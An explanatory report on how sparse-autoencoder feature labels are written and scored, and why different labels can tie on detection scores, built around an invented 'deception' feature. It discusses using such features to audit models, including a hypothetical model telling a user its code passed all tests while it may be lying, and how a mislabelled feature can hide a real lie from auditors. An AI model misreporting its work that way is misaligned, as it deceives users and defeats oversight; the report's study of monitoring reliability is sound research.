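# When several explanations of a neural network feature predict its activations equally well

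## What a feature explanation is and how it is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in this field routinely label parts of a network with short descriptions in ordinary language, such as "responds to legal terms" or "responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge." Language models write most of these descriptions, and language models then check how well each one predicts when the part is active. Two descriptions with different meanings can pass that check equally well, in which case it gives no reason to believe one over the other.

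### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, successive layers of the network compute long lists of numbers called activations, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. A neuron is a single unit in one layer. Its activation on a given token is one number, near zero when the neuron is inactive and large when it responds strongly.

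Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, which makes it hard to describe a network neuron by neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) work from the common hypothesis that this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, giving each concept a direction in the space of activations (a fixed weighted mix of neurons) instead of its own neuron. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, and the overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. Here, "feature" means either a neuron or a direction that researchers treat as one unit to be explained.

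Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that they train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original list as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$, plus a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

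With directions of length one, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)$$

where the first term penalises a poor rebuild and the second penalises heavy use of features. Neither term mentions meaning. The SAE delivers a dictionary of directions with no names on them, and somebody has to supply the names afterwards.

An SAE can have millions of features to name. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and about 65% of those in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. SAEs in ordinary research use are smaller. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that they typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, and that studies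 relying on manual inspection usually inspect about a hundred.

### From activating texts to a label

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the automatic method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to write and score explanations for the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) later adapted the method to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released their code.

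They first run the model over 10 million tokens of text, in pieces of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it fires, emphasise the active tokens and list how strongly each one fired. They then ask a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) what the excerpts have in common and use its answer as the label. One feature, active on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", received a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

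The choice of excerpts affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the most strongly activating texts often produces concise, specific labels that miss the feature's weaker activations. They also found that sampling evenly across all activation strengths can produce labels too broad to be informative.

A judge, usually another language model, then tests the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in a set of texts. The label's writer should not have seen these texts, since a label can fit the examples it was based on by accident. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical current protocol, with separate sets of articles for writing and testing labels, about 500,000 tokens each. Each feature gets up to 50 excerpts where it fires and 50 random ones where it does not. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's.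 A harder variant replaces the random inactive excerpts with ones in which a feature with a similar direction fires.

### Two ways to compute the score

In simulation scoring, the method of Bills and colleagues, the judge predicts a number for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}$ over all tokens $t$ in the test texts, with bars for averages:

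$$r = \frac{\sum_{t} (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{t} (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t} (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. Scores in practice are often modest. Cunningham and colleagues listed the labels of the first five features in one of their dictionaries, which avoids cherry-picking. Among these, "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than no label at all.

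Detection scoring asks for less. The judge sees a whole excerpt and answers yes or no: is the feature active anywhere in it? Paulo and colleagues argue that this is closer to what a label is for. An SAE feature is silent on almost all text, so most of what there is to predict is whether it fires, and a good label should work as a binary classifier that separates active from inactive texts. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

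$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{inactive}]\big)$$

Guessing scores 0.5. Averaging the accuracy on active and inactive texts matters when active texts are rare, because otherwise a judge that always answered "inactive" would score highly. In a similar test called fuzzing, the judge sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are instances of the label. A label that names the right words but the wrong contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

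A judge can also get a good score for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature. The code that built the tests tended to mark more tokens in the inactive excerpts than in the active ones. A simple rule that only counted marks, given the number in the inactive excerpts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without the labels, while the language-model judges reached 0.838 with them. Scores can still depend on the label. On excerpts cut at random positions, one judge's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the real label and at 0.013 when it had another feature's label. Chen recommends counting a score as evidence about a label only if it beats every such label-blind rule on the same test.

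### How labels come about in 2026

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes summarising activating texts as still a prominent method. Newer methods use agents, which are language models that run experiments in a loop, to propose a label, test it and revise it. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 thought up counterexamples to its own explanations, and *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this systematic. A language model uses a draft label to write prompts that should activate the feature and neighbouring prompts that should not. The agent measures the share of each kind that behaves as the label predicts, combines the two shares into one score, and revises the label for up to ten rounds. Across 100 features, this method scored 91.4%, against 78.3% for an earlier agent.

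Liu and colleagues also separate what activates a feature from how the feature affects the model's output. A feature might fire on words about cats and, when researchers amplify it, make words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Among features with reliable descriptions of both their activating inputs and their effects on output, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%. Below, a label describes the texts on which a feature is active, unless stated otherwise.

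Meng and colleagues skip the texts altogether. They insert a feature's direction into a language model that they have trained to put such directions into words, and the model writes the label. Its output agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 56.1% of a sample from across the dictionary, in their best setting. The Neuronpedia labels were themselves summaries of activating texts, so agreement with them is not the same as being right. (Related methods describe a whole activation in free text, with reconstruction of the activation as the test.)

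Kim and colleagues stress that SAE features have no ground-truth explanations, that different explainer models often give contradictory labels for the same feature, and that different metrics can disagree about the same label. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat a feature description as a hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it predicts activation on unseen active and inactive texts, which is what an ordinary detection score measures. For stronger support, the label must hold up against hard counterexamples and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

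### When the evidence fits more than one hypothesis

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a question when two or more incompatible hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. For example, a patient's fever and cough may fit both influenza and COVID-19 until a laboratory test settles which it is. More evidence can remove this mild kind of underdetermination. In a stronger kind, two theories make the same predictions about every possible observation.

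The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named the mild kind the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. His example was a search for the best equation using five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 such equations, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error, each with a different account of which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that someone with many equally good models cannot determine which of them generated the data.

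The Rashomon set is the collection of all those good models. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define it (under the name "ε-level set") around a reference model $h_0$, usually the most accurate one available:

$$S_\varepsilon(h_0) = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{R}(h) \le \hat{R}(h_0) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of models, $\hat{R}(h)$ is the share of cases that model $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) uses a fixed ceiling on the loss instead of a margin above a reference model. Under either definition, the set depends on the class of models, the tolerance and the data. Marx and colleagues normally set the tolerance above zero, because a model that is slightly worse on the data at hand may be better in use.

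Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same case. In an example from Marx and colleagues, four linear classifiers each make 25 errors on the same 100 points, yet any two of them disagree on 50 points. They also examined the COMPAS dataset, which researchers use to study predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. There they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for more than 17% of the people. The Rashomon effect does not require such conflict, since two models can agree on every available case and still differ in which variables matter.

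### From models of data to labels of features

The step from models to labels is short, because a label in the hands of a judge already is a classifier. Its cases are text excerpts, and the outcome to predict is whether the feature is active. The class $\mathcal{H}$ becomes a list $L$ of candidate labels and the error becomes a score $s$. The tied set is then every label whose score comes within a chosen tolerance of the best:

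$$T_\varepsilon = \{\, \ell \in L : s(\ell) \ge \max_{\ell' \in L} s(\ell') - \varepsilon \,\}$$

Predictive multiplicity also applies to feature explanations. Two labels in the tied set may lead the judge to opposite predictions about the same excerpt. Such excerpts are disagreement inputs.

The analogy is loose in places. Unlike a regression equation, a label predicts nothing until a judge interprets it, so labels that tie with one judge may not tie with another. $L$ also holds only the candidates that someone or something has proposed, because nobody can list every English sentence. A researcher with access to the model can write a new text, feed it in and read off the feature's activation, whereas a statistician with court records can't rerun a defendant's life. A tie between labels is therefore often of the mild kind, which the right new text can break.

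### An invented example

This report uses one example throughout, and its feature and numbers are invented. A researcher scores four candidate labels for the feature by detection on 1,000 text snippets. The feature is active on 500 of them, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal.

| Label | Wording | Snippets right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | someone is deceiving another person | 860 | 0.860 |
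| B | a character in a story or game hides the truth | 858 | 0.858 |
| C | talk of secrets | 850 | 0.850 |
| D | conversation between people | 700 | 0.700 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the tied set contains A, B and C. Label D falls outside it, though even this loosely related label gets 200 more snippets right than guessing would. The order within the tied set means very little, because another random draw of 1,000 snippets would typically move a score near 0.86 by about 0.011 in either direction, more than five times the gap between A and B.

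Nearly all the deception in these snippets occurs in fiction. A villain who lies to the hero is both someone deceiving another person (A) and a character hiding the truth (B), so the two explanations lead to the same prediction. Their predictions differ for lies outside fiction, such as a fraudulent invoice or an employee's false report, but the 1,000 snippets contain hardly any of those.

Those are the cases that matter to someone checking a model for dishonesty. Suppose the feature fires while the model is telling a user that its code passed all the tests. If A is right, this is a reason to check carefully whether the tests ran, but if B is right, the model may only be treating the situation as something like a story. Auditors already face this problem in practice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model, describes using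 SAE features for deception and other concepts to flag training transcripts for review. The reviewers' pipeline had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it.

A false alarm of that sort takes up some of the reviewers' time. It is worse to adopt A when B is true and then find the feature inactive, because the auditor would take this as a sign that the model was being honest, even though the feature would also have been inactive during a real lie.

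## Why different explanations get the same score

Two labels can have nearly equal scores even when the judge's answers for them often differ. In the invented example, A ("someone is deceiving another person") scores only 0.010 higher than C ("talk of secrets"), yet the judge's answers for the two differ on 150 of the 1,000 snippets. A scores 0.002 higher than B ("a character in a story or game hides the truth"), and the answers for those two differ on only 20. These near-ties have different causes and call for different next steps.

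### The arithmetic of a tie

When the judge gives the same answer for two labels, both are right about that input or both are wrong, so the input adds nothing to the difference between their scores. When the answers differ, exactly one label is right, because the feature is either active or not. Let $n$ be the number of test inputs, $n_1$ the number that only the first label gets right, and $n_2$ the number that only the second gets right. Then

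$$s_1 - s_2 = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{n}$$

Every disagreement input falls under $n_1$ or $n_2$. If the scores are equal, then $n_1 = n_2$, and each label is wrong on exactly half of the disagreement inputs. This holds for accuracy, and also for balanced accuracy when the test has as many active inputs as inactive ones, as it does here. (Otherwise, work out the difference separately for active and inactive inputs and average the two.)

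| Pair | Only A right | Only the other right | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 | 9 | 849 | 131 |
| A and C | 80 | 70 | 780 | 70 |

It is hard to tell from the scores alone how often two labels disagree. A is wrong on 140 snippets and B on 142, so with these scores they could have disagreed on as few as 2 snippets or as many as 282.

### Too few texts that separate the labels

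A and B tie because they are either both right or both wrong on 980 of the 1,000 snippets. Even if one label had been right on all of the other 20, it would have scored only 0.020 higher. The 11-to-9 split on those 20 may also be meaningless. If the judge made random errors on 1% of its readings, two labels with identical meanings would still disagree on about 20 snippets.

Agreement on the test distribution puts no limit on disagreement elsewhere. Let $D$ be the set of all texts on which two labels disagree, $P(D)$ its share of the test distribution and $Q(D)$ its share of the texts met in use. The most one can say is

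$$Q(D) \le M \cdot P(D)$$

where $M$ is the largest factor by which any text is more common in use than in the test. Suppose that the 20 disagreement snippets are all lies outside fiction, and that such lies make up half of the transcripts an auditor reads. Then $M$ is at least 25, and a disagreement rate of 2% becomes 50%. If the test contains no lies outside fiction at all, $M$ is infinite and the bound is empty, so that two labels could agree on every test snippet and on nothing the auditor cares about.

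Researchers ran into this problem before SAEs came into use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier Google language model, using 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They showed annotators the ten sentences from a source that most strongly activated a neuron in the last layer, and asked whether the sentences had something in common. They also mixed in sets of ten random sentences without telling the annotators which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones.

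The patterns changed with the source. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources.

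Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the data. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, and neighbouring sentences tend to resemble each other, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction will look alike. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%). The annotators saw only ten top sentences at a time and made no predictions, so this was a weaker test than a modern detection score. But a detection score computed only on Quora questions could not have shown whether the song label held on Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

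### Errors in different places

A and C disagree on 150 snippets, but their errors on these nearly cancel. Only A is right on 80 of them, such as a lie that nobody calls a secret, and only C is right on the other 70, such as a conversation about a confidential merger. Each label seems to capture something the other misses, so it may be worth looking for a better description than either. A label that was right wherever A or C is right would be correct on 780 + 150 = 930 snippets, a score of 0.930.

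The feature's activations on the disagreement inputs, where the judge answers yes for one label and no for the other, hint at a better description. If the feature is active on nearly all of them, the right description is wider than A or C alone, perhaps "keeping the truth from someone". If it is inactive on nearly all of them, the description should be narrower, perhaps "lying about a secret". If it is active on some and inactive on others, the boundary between active and inactive inputs lies somewhere else, and joining the two labels with "or" or "and" will not describe it.

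Even when one broad description fits a feature, the feature may be polysemantic, with two unrelated meanings. For example, "keeping the truth from someone" and "lies, or confidential business" could get the same score, although the first describes one concept and the second describes two. Texts that fit only the first, such as one about a doctor silently withholding a diagnosis, would distinguish them.

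### Gaps smaller than the noise

A small lead may also be due to chance. If neither label were better, each disagreement input would be like a coin toss, and $n_1 - n_2$ would typically differ from zero by about the square root of the number of disagreement inputs. That is 12 snippets for A and C, and 4.5 for A and B. A's leads of 10 over C and 2 over B are both smaller than this, so neither is evidence that A is better.

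More snippets would help. If the rates stayed the same, A's lead over C would reach twice its typical error at about 6,000 snippets, and A's lead over B would do so at about 20,000. But if those 20,000 snippets came from the same fiction-heavy source, they would show only which label does better on fiction-heavy text.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a feature's score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They used about 250 SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. When they redrew the activating examples at random, the share for detection scores was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07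 on Apertus. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Changing the model that wrote the labels did less damage, with shares of 0.75 and 0.85.

These figures suggest that a lead of 0.01 from a single draw is weak evidence that one label is better. They don't directly give an error bar for one label, because the share also falls when all the features have similar scores. Scoring competing labels on the same snippets removes some of the noise, since a draw of difficult snippets tends to lower both scores.

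Mistakes by the judge are harder to deal with. Random mistakes average out over many snippets, but if the judge consistently misreads a label, testing another 20,000 snippets won't help. Van der Ben and colleagues used the same judge throughout, so their results don't account for this source of error.

### Metrics that hardly react to a wrong label

Some ties come from the formula for the score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron that is active on pets and test it on six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of active inputs that fit the label, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron is active, is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only "pet" has a perfect intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs that are active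 and fit the label divided by the number that are active or fit it.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics with two checks based on this idea. They started from a list of the inputs that contain the correct concept for a neuron. To imitate a label that was too narrow, they removed about half of the entries at random. To imitate one that was too broad, they added wrong inputs at random until the list was about twice as long. Any sensible metric should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the checks on simulated neurons and on real neurons from image and language models. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of the neurons in every test.

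Five metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the results on real neurons for some of the other metrics.

| Metric | Score fell after removing half the entries | Score fell after doubling the list |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
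| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation on half top-activating, half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detection, barely penalizes labels that are too broad, because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on one input in 1,000 and a label matches exactly those inputs. A broader label that matches twice as many inputs, including all the active ones, adds false alarms on only one in 999 inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.9995. Precision drops from 1 to 0.5, and F1 from 1 to 0.67. In a detection test with 500 random inactive snippets, the broader label would make half an error on average, so it would usually tie with the correct one.

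A better metric can break such a tie if the test set keeps active and inactive texts in their natural proportions. But two labels that lead to identical predictions on the test set get identical scores on all 18 metrics, because each metric is calculated only from the feature's activations and the label's predictions. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing their checks necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

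### Random networks and random directions

A feature can get a high score even when the model has not learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token entered the model as fresh random noise.

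Features of an untrained network can be easy to label, probably partly because each word still enters the network as its own fixed list of numbers, and random layers preserve much of that structure. One feature in an untrained copy of the largest model was active on the word "papers", and its label was about that word. The label may describe quite accurately when the feature is active, but its score is no evidence that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

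In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reported that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the labelling pipeline partly explained it. Other methods do show a gap between random and trained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's own dimensions, without an SAE. Features from random versions of three models scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on average, against 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that SAE features from a random GPT-2 could still reach high detection scores. So the problem remains for SAEs, though it does not affect every method equally.

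Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the dictionary. In one of three variants, they started an SAE with random feature directions and let each direction move only slightly during training, keeping its cosine similarity to the starting point at 0.8 or more. They call this a soft-frozen decoder. The results were fairly close to those of a fully trained SAE:

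| Test | Soft-frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score of the labels | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Identifying a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact in the output while leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The "random" features were still partly trained. The encoder, which decides when each feature is active, was trained, and the directions could also change. A direction of length one that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still gain a new component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder completely, only about 30% of the features had labels scoring above 0.7. Across all their frozen variants, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and in 20 of 30 on changing facts. They present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate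 SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, which seems right. Their results imply that a detection score of 0.88 is weak evidence that the model uses a feature's direction.

### What every test takes for granted

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own, because deriving a prediction also requires auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. Detection scoring relies on at least two such assumptions, that the judge reads the label correctly and that the feature is a fixed object for the label to describe.

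Suppose the feature is active on a snippet about a poker player who bluffs, but the judge, using label A, answers no. Label A may be wrong, or the judge may not count bluffing as deception, and the snippet alone can't settle which. Misreading can also create a tie. If the judge ignores the words "in a story or game" in label B, it will treat B exactly like A, and the two labels will tie on every text, including lies outside fiction. A researcher can check for this by giving the judge label B and a fraudulent invoice. The judge should answer no, whether or not the feature is active on the invoice.

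van der Ben and colleagues have some evidence on this assumption, because they also reworded labels while keeping the meaning. Detection scores held up well, with 0.82 of the variation on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus still coming from lasting differences between features. For fuzzing the figures were 0.24 and 0.27, so a tie or a lead in fuzzing scores may depend on the choice of words.

The assumption that the feature is a fixed object can fail even within one SAE dictionary. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two perpendicular feature directions of length one, and suppose the dictionary also contains $d_3 = (d_2 - d_1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

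$$d_1 + d_2 = 2d_1 + \sqrt{2}\,d_3$$

Both decompositions rebuild the same activation with the same error, and each uses two active features. If the three directions are labeled "conversation", "deception" and "deception without conversation", one decomposition represents the text as conversation plus deception. The other represents it as a lot of conversation plus deception without conversation, which is a strange description of a text in which two people are talking.

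A penalty on the sum of the activations would favour the left side here (2 against about 3.4). Many current SAEs have no such penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the largest activations, a design called TopK. A trained encoder does return one definite answer for each input, so a label can still be right or wrong about that SAE. But another encoder for the same dictionary could return the other decomposition. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even where dictionaries are fairly stable from one training run to the next, the feature activations often are not. (Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, face a similar problem, since several circuits can account for the same behaviour.)

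The dictionary of features can vary a good deal between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the activations were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

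Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to study which features reappear across runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is far more than Paulo and Belrose's figure might suggest, though the models and dictionary sizes were different. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The features that rarely reappeared had lower detection scores on average and mattered less for reconstructing the activations. But as a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs were dividing up a real region in different ways, not just fitting noise.

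Few features reappeared in the random GPT-2, so reappearance also separated trained from random networks, which detection scores did not do reliably. A feature that reappears may still share its label with many others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) found 101 of 722 hand-labelled features under the label "plural nouns". But reappearance is a useful check before trying to resolve a tie. If the invented feature appears in SAEs trained with other seeds, it makes sense to ask whether A or B describes something in the model. If it appears in only one SAE, the choice between A and B may only concern that SAE's dictionary.

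## Listing the explanations that score equally and measuring their disagreement

An automatic labelling run usually returns one label per feature, so a tie stays hidden until someone collects rival labels and scores them too. Researchers who study Rashomon sets of neural networks have the same problem with models. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, fine-tuned a large pool of language models on each task, changing only the random seed, and kept 100 whose error was within 3 percentage points of the lowest in the pool. These 100 stood in for the full Rashomon set, which is too large to list. The recipe needs one extra step for labels, because two differently worded labels can mean the same thing:

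1. Generate candidates with several explainer models, several prompts and several samples of activating texts.
2. Merge candidates that lead the judge to the same predictions.
3. Score the rest on the same held-out texts, with the same judge.
4. Keep every label whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

### Generating and merging candidates

The candidates need to differ in meaning, and an easy way to get different ones is to vary the sample of texts. The list should include labels based on the most strongly activating texts and labels based on an even sample, since the two tend to err in opposite directions. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) describes two more ways to get varied explanations from a language model, which in that paper explains tabular data. One is to hide a random 20% of the input variables in each round, so that the model has to explain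 the outcome with the rest. The other is to start parallel runs from reworded prompts. For an SAE feature, a researcher could hide some of the activating texts instead of input variables. It may also help to show the explainer model the leading label and ask for a rival that fits the same texts but means something else.

Comparing predictions is a safer way to find paraphrases than comparing wording, because "lies in fiction" and "lies outside fiction" share most of their words but describe entirely different texts. Two labels can be merged if the judge's answers for them differ no more often than its answers for a single label across two separate runs. The texts for this check should come from many sources. In the invented example, the judge's answers for A ("someone is deceiving another person") and B ("a character in a story or game hides the truth") differ on so few of the 1,000 snippets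 that random errors could explain the differences. A check on those snippets alone could therefore merge the two labels that most need to stay separate. A judge that treats B as meaning A would merge them on any texts, so a person should also review the merged groups.

The candidate explanations must be scored on texts that were not used to produce any of them. If an agent revised its explanation after looking at its errors on some texts, the final version must be scored on new ones.

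Labels that tie on one metric may not tie on another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, defines Rashomon sets with several metrics, so that two models belong to the same set only if they are close on every one. A researcher could likewise require labels to be close on both balanced accuracy and F1, with F1 computed on texts in their natural proportions. This would remove a label that ties with the others only because balanced accuracy barely penalises labels that are too broad.

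### Labels that nobody proposed

No matter how varied the prompts are, the list contains only explanations that some model or person thought to write. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls the corresponding difficulty in science the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, without thinking of others that fit their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. His main examples include nineteenth-century theories of heredity.

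In the invented example, nobody has proposed the explanation "the reader knows something that a character does not". It would match most scenes in which a villain lies to the hero, but also a scene in which a family sleeps while a fire starts downstairs, which involves no deception. The scores of A, B, C and D give no information about how well this explanation would predict the activations.

Labels are much easier to think of than scientific theories, since a language model can write thousands of them in an afternoon. Having so many helps, but explainer models trained on similar text and given similar prompts may all miss the same idea. Ganesh and colleagues make a related point about developers who adopt popular models and settings without examining them and end up with systems that behave alike.

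Marx and colleagues measured how much an incomplete list can matter. Their COMPAS result, in which a single classifier changed the predictions for 17% of people, came from an exact search of all linear classifiers within 1 percentage point of the lowest error. It also showed that 44% of people could receive a different prediction from at least one of these classifiers. When they repeated the analysis with a convenient pool of 1,100 classifiers from a standard software package, the figures fell to 7% and 10%. They conclude that a convenient pool can reveal conflicting predictions but cannot rule them out.

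No optimiser can search all English descriptions, so any figure from a list of labels has the same weakness as the pool of 1,100. But a researcher can adapt the search that Marx and colleagues used. For each person in the data, they looked for the most accurate classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction, and checked whether its error was within the tolerance. With labels, the researcher would pick a text that matters, such as a fraudulent invoice, and ask several explainer models for the best description of the feature that gives the opposite answer to A's on that text. If one of these descriptions scores about as well as A, it joins the tied set. Hsu and Calmon found more disagreement by adjusting the weights of trained networks to push individual predictions as far as the loss limit allowed than by training 100 networks from random starting points.

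A new label can also end a tie, by scoring far above A, B and C.

### How wide to make the tolerance

Published tolerances are often round numbers, such as 1 or 3 percentage points. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use, so the tolerance depends on the size of the test. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide a way to calculate this tolerance. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, since labelling is a search for a concept that matches a given neuron and training is a search for a network that matches human labels. Theorems about how far a measured accuracy can be from the true one therefore apply to both.

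Let $\hat{s}(\ell)$ be a label's score on $n$ test texts, and $s(\ell)$ the score it would get on the whole distribution that the texts come from. Their Theorem 3.1 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the two differ by at most $r$ for all $K$ candidates at once. For accuracy,

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that one label's score is off by more than $r$ by $2e^{-2nr^2}$. The chance that at least one of $K$ labels is off by that much is at most $K$ times this bound. Setting $2Ke^{-2nr^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

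Now let $\ell^*$ be the candidate with the highest true score and $\hat{\ell}$ the one with the highest measured score. If no score is off by more than $r$, then

$$\hat{s}(\ell^*) \ge s(\ell^*) - r \ge s(\hat{\ell}) - r \ge \hat{s}(\hat{\ell}) - 2r$$

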